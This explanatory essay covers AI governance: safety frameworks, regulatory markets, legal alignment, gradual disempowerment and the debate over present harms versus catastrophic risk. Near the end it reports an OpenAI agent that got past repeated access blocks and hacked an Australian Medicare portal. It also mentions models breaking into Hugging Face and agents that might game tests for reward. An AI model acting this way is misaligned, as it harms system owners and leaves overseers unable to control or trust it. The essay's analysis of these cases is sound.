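Frontier developers mostly follow their own safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards require an organization to search for risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and compare the result with a limit it has justified. The companies tend to start from a fixed list of risks and test mainly for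 capabilities. They rarely explain their thresholds or how a test score translates into a probability of harm.

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies' thresholds more often describe a disaster to avoid. With so few AI catastrophes to learn from, inventing a probability to match aviation's would not make a company safer. But companies could still explain why they chose their thresholds and how uncertain they are, and most don't.

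The companies are ahead in some respects. Several use quick tests to decide when a model needs a thorough examination, and some provide for incident reporting and outside testing, which general risk standards rarely cover. They can also revise their rules at any time, while the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years. The study recommends combining the two approaches, which seems sensible, though the freedom to revise safety rules quickly also lets companies weaken them.

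*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a later paper by Ziosi and colleagues from Oxford, Berkeley and their partners, describes unresolved problems at five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It sorts them by whether scientists disagree on the answer, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or people know what to do but aren't doing it properly.

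The distinction is useful because the three kinds need different remedies. For example, most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although several methods exist to help them. A regulator could require a company to make such a list now, but couldn't require it to estimate the probability of a disaster when nobody knows how. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions. It also warns that a short list of problems in one area may mean only that researchers don't yet understand the area well enough to identify them.

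### Do voluntary standards become paperwork?

Researchers and consultants read the Berkeley profiles. Ziosi and colleagues cite the general-purpose profile among independent proposals for managing frontier risks, and Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, a compliance vendor's guide, draws on the agentic one. There is much less evidence that frontier developers follow the profiles. No large developer seems to have published a step-by-step account of following one, and nobody seems to have measured whether companies that use a profile have fewer incidents.

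Experience in information security suggests that such a study would be hard to interpret. The British government says that organizations with the basic controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But careful organizations are more likely to join the scheme, so the controls may account for only part of the difference.

Critics therefore reasonably argue that voluntary standards turn into paperwork. A company under pressure to release a model can fill in the forms, call the risk acceptable and release it. Speeki describes risk mapping as a document that many organizations file and reopen only when something goes wrong. Speeki sells compliance services, so it has an interest in saying this, but Target's certificate suggests the problem is real.

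The main reply is that laws and contracts later make voluntary standards compulsory. Barrett and colleagues present their profile as "soft law" that regulators can consult when they write binding rules. This has happened before in cybersecurity. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary when it came out in 2014, but a presidential order in 2017 required federal agencies to use it. Card companies contractually require shops to meet the payment card standard.

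A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company from liability under the law if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized risk framework. It is unclear whether Berkeley's profile would count as a recognized framework. The EU's Code of Practice covers many of the same topics as the Berkeley documents, but that doesn't show that its drafters drew on them.

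In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and international partners also issued guidance on adopting AI agents, which groups the security risks into five categories, according to Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems for public comment. Legislators could later adopt these documents as well, but neither binds companies yet.

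The Berkeley team doesn't think voluntary standards are enough. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published in Tech Policy Press, the team called for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models, and for regulators with the authority and money to enforce them. Companies will still produce paperwork after standards are adopted into law. The Texas defense gives them a new reason to document everything, because the documents may protect them in court. A judge would then have to decide whether a company had substantially complied with guidance that NIST designed not to be a checklist.

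## Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute: alignment as a problem of institutions

Some of the best-known researchers connected with the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto argue that aligning AI is partly a matter of building institutions that show AI systems and their makers what society expects and penalize them for ignoring it. They think AI raises a problem that societies already face with people and companies. No employer can write down everything an employee should do, and no legislature can do it for companies, so courts, social norms and markets fill the gaps imperfectly, as when a judge interprets a vague safety standard.

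This approach can draw on centuries of experience, because people have always had to rely on others whose interests differ from their own. Its weakness is that these institutions were built for people, who fear fines, dismissal and disgrace, and whose labor society needs. An AI system may not fear anything, and it may make human labor less necessary.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, was the institute's first director after the 2019 founding gift. David Lie, a computer security researcher, now leads it. In 2026, 21 members took 24 papers and seven position papers to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the institute helped host a panel on what the history of religion can teach us about AI. The members' work is varied, and much of it is unrelated to the argument that alignment is a problem of institutions. That argument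 comes mainly from Hadfield and her co-authors, and she published an important part of it before the institute existed.

### Why no reward function is complete

A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Economists have known for decades that hardly anyone can write one, because people can't foresee everything and drafting takes time. Some facts, such as how hard an employee tried, are impossible to prove in court. Sometimes both sides leave a question open because they will know more later.

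In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the theory of incomplete contracts to reward functions, the rules that give an AI system a score for each action in each situation. They conclude that a flawed reward function is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps.

Their main example is a robot that moves boxes across a room. Suppose it earns one point per box and can move 60 an hour in a straight line. Then somebody puts a vase in its path, and going around it would cut the total to 50. The designer's reward doesn't mention vases because there were none in the room when it was written. The robot earns more points by going straight, so it does, and breaks the vase.

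The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the next obstacle might be a laptop. A penalty for changing anything in the room would also discourage the robot from moving boxes. And sometimes breaking the vase is the right thing to do, such as when the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need immediately. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hurt their chances of recovery.

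Suppose the employer hires a woman to do the job for $1 a box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either. She walks around the vase because she expects other people to react if she breaks it. The probability that they will think she did wrong is p, and c is the dollar value of what she would then lose through damages, lost work or shame. Going around costs her $10 an hour, so she does it if p × c is more than $10. With p at 0.9 and c at $200, the expected cost of breaking the vase is $180. If the boxes hold emergency supplies, p might fall to 0.02 and the expected cost to $4, so she goes straight ahead.

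The contract works because a community backs it. If the worker and her employer disagree about the vase, a court can decide what the contract implied. Because both of them know this in advance, they can safely sign such a short contract.

To behave as well as the worker, a robot would have to predict p, the community's judgment, in situations its designer never imagined, and give that prediction some weight when choosing what to do, as the worker does through c. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't want designers to program in a list of values, because norms vary too much between places and change over time. They also distinguish predicting the community's judgment from learning an individual's preferences, which much alignment research tries to do. The two can conflict, for example if a customer is happy for the robot to break a neighbor's vase.

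Predicting p looked very hard in 2018. Language models have since learned a great deal about norms from human writing, and most chatbots would advise going around the vase. Giving the prediction enough weight now looks harder than making it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had almost certainly learned from their training data that people disapprove of hacking. Models also face no obvious equivalent of the prison sentence that a human hacker risks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties are difficult to apply to machines, and suggest building something like guilt into them.

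That suggestion doesn't solve the original problem, since somebody still has to train the guilt into the system and check that it works in new situations. But one general habit of respecting norms may be easier to get right than an endless list of harms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct score for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

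If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that in such cases it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, or drop it. Similarly, a developer who can measure whether a coding agent's tests pass, but not whether it repaired the code honestly, may make the agent worse by rewarding test results more strongly.

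### Regulatory markets

An institution needs a lot of technical skill to fill gaps in the rules for AI companies. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments don't have enough of it to write detailed rules. If industry standards bodies write the details instead, voters can't hold them to account for what are often choices about values. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would cover.

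They propose a market in regulation. A government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one. The private regulators can set requirements, inspect companies and impose fines, and they compete for clients on cost and efficiency. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a license, which is meant to keep regulators from competing by being lenient.

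Hadfield and Clark use the example of AI models that might help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its models to find weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which companies deserved a license. At first they would apply a general test of whether a company's work justified "high confidence" that even skilled attackers couldn't get dangerous help from the model. They would make the test more specific as they learned more. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to attract investors and engineers who would never work for a government agency.

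Hadfield and Clark's own survey of AI rules suggests that they underestimate how quickly governments can write technical rules. A public standards body in China quickly wrote one that requires generative models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. Hadfield and Clark note, however, that nobody knows how this affects the quality or cost of the models.

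The obvious danger of a regulatory market is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. In the years before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation authority had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing. Hadfield and Clark blame both failures largely on weak government oversight, since the law shielded the rating agencies from liability and the aviation authority lacked money for inspections.

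A private regulator that goes easy on a client gains g but loses a license worth L with probability q. It has a financial reason to stay honest only if q × L is greater than g. Most of Hadfield and Clark's replies to the problem of capture amount to ways of raising q. Officials would watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, so they could watch each more closely. Rivals would have a reason to report a regulator that cheated. Governments could also limit each regulator's share of the market so that closing one would be feasible.

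These replies are fairly convincing for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count and a lenient regulator's clients would have more of them. They are much weaker for biological weapons. A strict regulator and a careless one would probably both have a record of zero attacks until the first attack. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise it was supposed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff, and that the plan can't make up for a lack of political will. They also concede that a market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Not many more companies than that develop frontier AI, and a regulator with five possible clients would find it hard to risk offending one.

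*Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market, in which governments pay private regulators, and warns against rewarding those regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have found.

### What legislatures have tried

The idea has spread quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the regulatory markets paper as one of its biggest inspirations, and several American legislatures have since taken up parts of a similar model.

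The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. That presumption no longer appears in the official digest of the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to take steps toward selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". Newsom also signed a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors.

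Dropping the presumption removed a strong incentive for developers to take part, but it was probably right, because nobody yet knew how good the certificates would be and the presumption would have made it harder for victims to win in court. In CIO Dive, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, calls the laws a first step toward a system where more audits are required or expected.

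Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means following a safety framework that the developer wrote. This falls well short of a government setting outcomes. The law also tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but hardly any exist for AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes business groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". These groups were opposing a bill, but the Center for Democracy and Technology also thinks it remains notoriously difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

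The closest match to Hadfield and Clark's plan is in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft under which a federal center would have licensed verifiers and revoked licenses where necessary. Large frontier developers would have had to hire a verifier twice a year. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which aims to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers, according to Fathom (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored the California bill. Congress hadn't passed it by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, verifiers would have no public target to meet, and Hadfield and Clark's plan relied on such targets to keep voters in charge.

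So no American legislature has tested the full plan, and nobody can yet say from experience whether competition would improve oversight or weaken it.

### Losing influence without a revolt

All of this assumes that governments will keep wanting to protect people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who holds a chair at the institute, doubts that we can take this for granted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled.

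"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and officials. We rarely notice how much this need protects us, because no society has ever been without it.

They use coffee as an example. You can buy a cup because thousands of strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it. They do so because you have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

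Suppose AI made an economy six times larger but cut labor's share from 60% to 10%. Total wages would be unchanged, since 10% of 600 equals 60% of 100. If prices held steady, workers could buy as much as before. But they would account for a much smaller share of demand, so companies would have less reason to care what workers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy until even necessities were hard to afford.

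A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens and more on the companies, which could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This could all happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

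The main objection is that people would still own the companies and be able to vote. They would have years to notice what was happening, and they could tax AI profits and share out the money. Retired people do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related point that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people more time to respond.

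Oil-producing countries offer some evidence for both sides. Many governments funded by oil tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it already had strong institutions when the oil was found. Norway's case suggests the outcome isn't inevitable, and that voters should secure their rights to income and representation while governments still need them. The comparison has limits, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

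The paper therefore works better as a warning than as a forecast. It also raises a problem for the rest of the institutional approach. Courts and norms influence powerful organizations partly because those organizations depend on people's cooperation. If that dependence fades, the institutions that were supposed to align AI may weaken too. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would allow more time to respond but wouldn't change the direction of the trend. Duvenaud helped organize a third workshop in spring 2026 on what kind of society could remain stable after AI matches human abilities.

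### Teaching models to reason like judges

Legal alignment tries to use existing law more directly, to guide the AI systems themselves. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield and Zittrain, argue that law can help specify how a system should behave and help make it behave that way. They present this as an addition to other alignment methods. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) describes the law's role as changing from an umpire that penalizes an AI system's mistakes to a coach that gives it good examples to copy.

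Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had laid some of the groundwork in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), which argues that legal theorists and alignment researchers have the same basic problem. Both want to shape how a powerful decision-maker will handle cases nobody has thought of yet, and they have to do it largely with words.

Caputo recommends combining general principles with decided cases. A principle such as "don't damage other people's property without a good reason" is too vague to guide the box-moving robot. It becomes clearer once cases have established that saving ten minutes is not a good reason to break a window, but rescuing someone from a fire is. The robot can then compare the situation with the vase and the medical supplies to each case, using the principle to determine which similarities matter. Without the principle, it might treat the fire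 case as irrelevant because a vase isn't a window.

In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that computers couldn't reason like lawyers because they could find similar cases but couldn't judge which similarities were important, though he thought that might change. Caputo thinks alignment research now aims to supply the principles needed for that judgment. Companies are already writing some of them down in the AI "constitutions" that Berkman Klein has been discussing.

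Comparing a model to a judge is useful for writing instructions, but the two work under different conditions. A judge hears both sides, usually after the event, and has months to decide. An agent typically hears only from its user and acts within seconds, so other people whose property it might damage have no chance to object. A bad judgment also binds relatively few people before a higher court can correct it, whereas thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake at once.

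Another difficulty is that a model's written opinion may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Oxford researchers argued in a 2025 paper, which AIGI summarizes, that the step-by-step reasoning models write out can misrepresent their actual reasoning. Judges sometimes rationalize too, but they publish their reasons, and lawyers can attack those reasons on appeal. A judge's reasons also matter even when they are insincere because they bind other courts, whereas a model's reasons normally do not bind any later decision, even by the same model.

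The deepest difference between a judge and an AI model is the source of their authority. A judge's power comes from a constitution and a public appointment, and a legislature can change the law the judge applies. A model's principles, such as Claude's constitution, come from a company. Improving the model's legal reasoning or training it on more case law wouldn't fix this. A person harmed by the model's interpretation would need to appeal to a body with the power to make the company change it. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether societies would need special legal institutions to resolve ambiguities for robots.

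## Should present harms or catastrophic risks come first?

Hearing appeals from people an AI system has wronged takes money and skilled staff, as does testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and few governments have enough for both. The disagreement over which dangers matter most is therefore partly about what to do first.

Scholars who put present harms first, including many in Europe's law faculties, begin with people who have already been harmed, such as a mother whom a welfare agency's software wrongly accused of fraud. A court can examine her loss without relying on a forecast, and officials can check whether a new rule prevents similar cases. Such harms also fall most heavily on people with little money or influence. Critics of the focus on catastrophe say that asking these people to wait creates what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg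 and Miller, 2025) describes as "deferred justice".

Scholars who put catastrophic risks first, as many at Oxford do, can accept all of this. They reply that although a court can make the agency repay the mother, nobody can reverse a catastrophe, so prevention has to start before there is any harm to examine. They also point to scale. A program that cut the chance of a disaster killing 100 million people by a tenth of a percentage point would save 100,000 lives on average, far more than most programs against present harms could.

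Nobody can measure a reduction in catastrophic risk of a tenth of a percentage point. If the real reduction is a thousand times smaller, the figure falls to 100 lives. But the case for present harms also has a weakness, because the harms that are easiest to document aren't necessarily the worst. Some present harms are irreversible too, since a repayment doesn't give anyone back the years they spent in prison.

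Other researchers think the two kinds of danger share causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 position paper, argues that today's systems could worsen other threats to humanity, as well as harming people now. For instance, a social media feed that spreads false claims about vaccines would make a severe pandemic harder to control. Weak accountability could also contribute to both kinds of danger, since a company that doesn't have to explain a rejected loan to the applicant may not have to explain an alarming test result to a government.

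Concentrated power is another common cause, and many specialists worry about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The top choices were weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of experts, centralization of power (23.5%), and disinformation (22.1%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top choices were picked only about twice as often as they would have been by chance.

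Some choices are easier because present harms and catastrophic risks can share causes. Stronger whistleblower protection, for example, could help employees expose both a biased hiring tool and a concealed safety test. Other choices remain hard because a measure may address only one kind of harm, as with a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with biological weapons but does not help the mother.

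### The distraction argument

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. More recently, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" policy conversations about AI that September.

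The argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are scarce.
2. Talk of catastrophe draws them away from present harms.
3. The victims of present harms are worse off as a result.

The first premise is plainly true of a parliamentary committee's calendar or the EU AI Office's small evaluation unit, but less clearly true of money. If Open Philanthropy hadn't funded CSET and Oxford's program, it might not have spent the money on lawyers for welfare claimants. Public interest in AI can also grow, as it did after ChatGPT's release.

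One version of the second premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw concern away from the people AI is harming now. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. They accept, however, that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the executives, but not of everyone who shares their stated fears.

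Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from present harms. In three experiments in 2024, three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

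The 10,800 participants came from the online panel Prolific. Of these, 1,500 were British and the rest lived in the United States. Reading about extinction raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

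One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 for that change, which fits poorly with a drop of 0.42 points. But the two experiments weren't identical. In the second, half of the participants were British, and every participant rated only one statement about each kind of outcome instead of all of them.

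A bigger limitation is that the ratings left out scarcity, the argument's first premise. Participants could give both kinds of risk a ten, but a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks, which is closer to the committee's problem, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the separate ratings. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, concludes that the result is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes likewise says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

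To find out whether talk of catastrophe has changed lawmakers' priorities, someone would have to compare hearings, budgets or draft rules from before and after such talk increased. This is hard because ChatGPT changed so much else at around the same time. The EU's Code of Practice is one suggestive case, because discrimination was dropped from the risks that every signatory must assess, contrary to the priorities of fundamental rights scholars.

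The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's rules on hiring systems but not those on frontier models. The main arguments for the delay had little to do with extinction, so anyone who cites it as evidence that present victims lost out because of talk of catastrophe first has to rule out ordinary lobbying.

Sinha's example has a similar problem. The Hugging Face breach helped trigger the September debate, and discussing an actual break-in isn't obviously a distraction from real events.

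Some evidence suggests that attention to present harms could even help people who fear catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that the public becomes more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction. But a focus on present harms can also leave people out. The paper on the UN's digital compact points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models, and argues that neither talk of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI does to poorer countries.

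### How far apart are the researchers?

The two sides could work together in universities, whatever happens in parliaments. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers do so. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's social effects, held from 2020 to 2025. They then searched the papers for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

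A paper counted as safety if it matched only safety terms, as ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and as mixed if it matched both. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

Next they drew a network of people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The connections between the communities also depended on few people. For any safety researcher and ethics researcher, you can look for the shortest chain of co-authors that links them. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, and so does that of the version published in July 2026, but the results table gives it for authors.)

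Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide is built into how the field is organized. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because 51% of the authors in the network had published work in both areas. They describe the 83.1% as collaboration among people who work exclusively in one area, but that can't be quite right. Two people who work exclusively in different areas can't have written a paper together, because the paper would give at least one of them work in both areas, yet 16.9% of the collaborations cross between the areas. The calculation must therefore have assigned many people with mixed records to one side, probably the side where they had done more work.

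The method also makes co-authors look alike, because writing a safety paper together moves both people's scores toward safety. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but shuffling removes this automatic similarity along with any real preference for working with one's own side.

The same check makes the 5% figure much less striking. With shuffled labels, the best-connected 5% still accounted for 86.4% of the chains, compared with 88.1% in the real data. So a few prolific people account for most of the chains however you divide the network. In another of their tables, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other (coincidentally the same number as above), compared with 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. At that distance, ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another, despite the supposed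 divide between the two groups.

The study's keywords also cause problems for readers interested in governance. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are both on the ethics list, so a paper on regulating extinction risks could count as ethics or as mixed. "Robustness" and "jailbreaking" terms are on the safety list, though a paper on getting a chatbot to produce insults may have nothing to do with catastrophe. The study's two communities therefore correspond only roughly, at best, to the two sides of the argument over priorities.

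The study also leaves out law and policy journals, where many people at the university centers publish. Researchers do collaborate across the divide in that literature. Hadfield and Zittrain wrote with Nicholas Caputo, of Oxford's governance initiative, about legal alignment, and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 lists Narayanan and Kapoor as authors alongside Yoshua Bengio. These few examples don't show how common such collaboration is. The study is good evidence that few conference papers use both vocabularies, but fairly weak evidence that the two groups avoid each other.

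Roytburg and Miller's proposal for shared tests would be useful either way. A model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups of people fairly, so a developer who improved one at the expense of the other would have to reveal the tradeoff.

### What the centers ask for

People who disagree about priorities can still want the same rules. The table compares typical positions, but views vary within every center, and Princeton's researchers don't clearly belong to either side.

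| Measure | Emphasis on present harms | Emphasis on catastrophic risk | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Organizations that use AI should assess its effects on people's rights | Outsiders should test the most capable models and verify developers' thresholds | Mainly over regulators' staff and money |
| Incident reporting | Include discrimination and wrongful decisions | Include escapes and near misses, even if nobody was hurt | Small, since one register can hold both |
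| Access for researchers | Broad access, including to records of real decisions | Deep access to models for trusted evaluators | Public scrutiny against security |
| Liability | Victims should be able to get compensation | Liability helps, but no company could pay for a catastrophe | Serious if developers get legal protection in return for safety measures |
| Open model weights | Outsiders can inspect and adapt the model | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Direct, for the most capable models |

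Much of the disagreement about access is over whom to trust. In 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and researchers elsewhere asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. This would help researchers testing for racial bias as much as those testing whether a model will help with weapons. Their interests diverge when an evaluator needs a company's secrets. Trager and colleagues designed their inspection plan to protect those secrets, but a journalist investigating a welfare algorithm needs the findings to become public.

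The conflict over liability is sharper. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might accept the legal presumption that California's original SB 813 offered certified developers, since certification could prevent a disaster that no lawsuit could remedy. But the presumption would only leave someone the model has already injured worse off. Zittrain's proposed liability cap has the same drawback, which shows that the conflict can arise even within a center that cares a lot about accountability.

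The two priorities conflict most clearly over open weights, because a developer has to choose whether to release them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. If a hiring model's weights are open, a researcher auditing it for bias can repeat her tests after the company withdraws it, and can change the training to find out where the bias comes from. But other users can download the same weights and remove the model's safeguards.

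Berkeley's advice to release models in stages narrows the dispute to the models that early testing suggests are dangerous, but it doesn't settle what to do with them. Keeping them closed leaves the best models with a handful of companies and governments, and concentrated power is one of the catastrophes Dafoe warned about in his Oxford agenda. So the people most worried about catastrophe have reasons to disagree with one another, and which side is right probably depends on how dangerous a given model is compared with those anyone can already download.

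### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

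The agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, without the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it told Services Australia, which runs the portal, by emailing an inbox for public tips. Nobody there noticed the email for nearly 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

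This case is hard to classify as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk. It had already happened, but no member of the public is known to have lost anything, no customer was using the model, and it was nowhere near a catastrophe. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but warned that there might be more serious ones in other areas.

Each side can still see its own concern in the incident. The AI Incident Database records that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks. Someone worried about loss of control would see a small example of a system getting past a barrier that should have stopped it in order to pursue its task. For a scholar of accountability, the more important fact may be that a company broke into a government's computers and, after documenting the break-in, took almost a month to tell the government. Both are right, and both would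 want faster reporting and outside checks on models that companies haven't released.

Australia's response contains both. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by adding a "failure to prevent" offense for developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Such an offense could remove the need to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

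These are still plans. The review behind them recommends that officials consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report and sets no starting date.

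The old division still matters for harms that wording doesn't cover. Services Australia, under its earlier name, ran an automated debt collection scheme called Robodebt, which unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, which doesn't require AI. A duty to report misaligned behavior wouldn't have exposed a scheme like this, because the software did what the government wanted. The people it pursued needed an explanation, a way to appeal and someone willing to stop the scheme. A regulator whose staff mostly test frontier models may not be able to offer them much of this.

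## How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

The Australian government had plenty of evidence against Robodebt by the time it stopped the scheme, because hundreds of thousands of people had already received unlawful demands for money. Lawmakers who wait usually have better evidence because more people have been harmed by then. But if they act early, they may regulate the wrong thing, as a hiring rule based only on the 2023 model's bias would have done.

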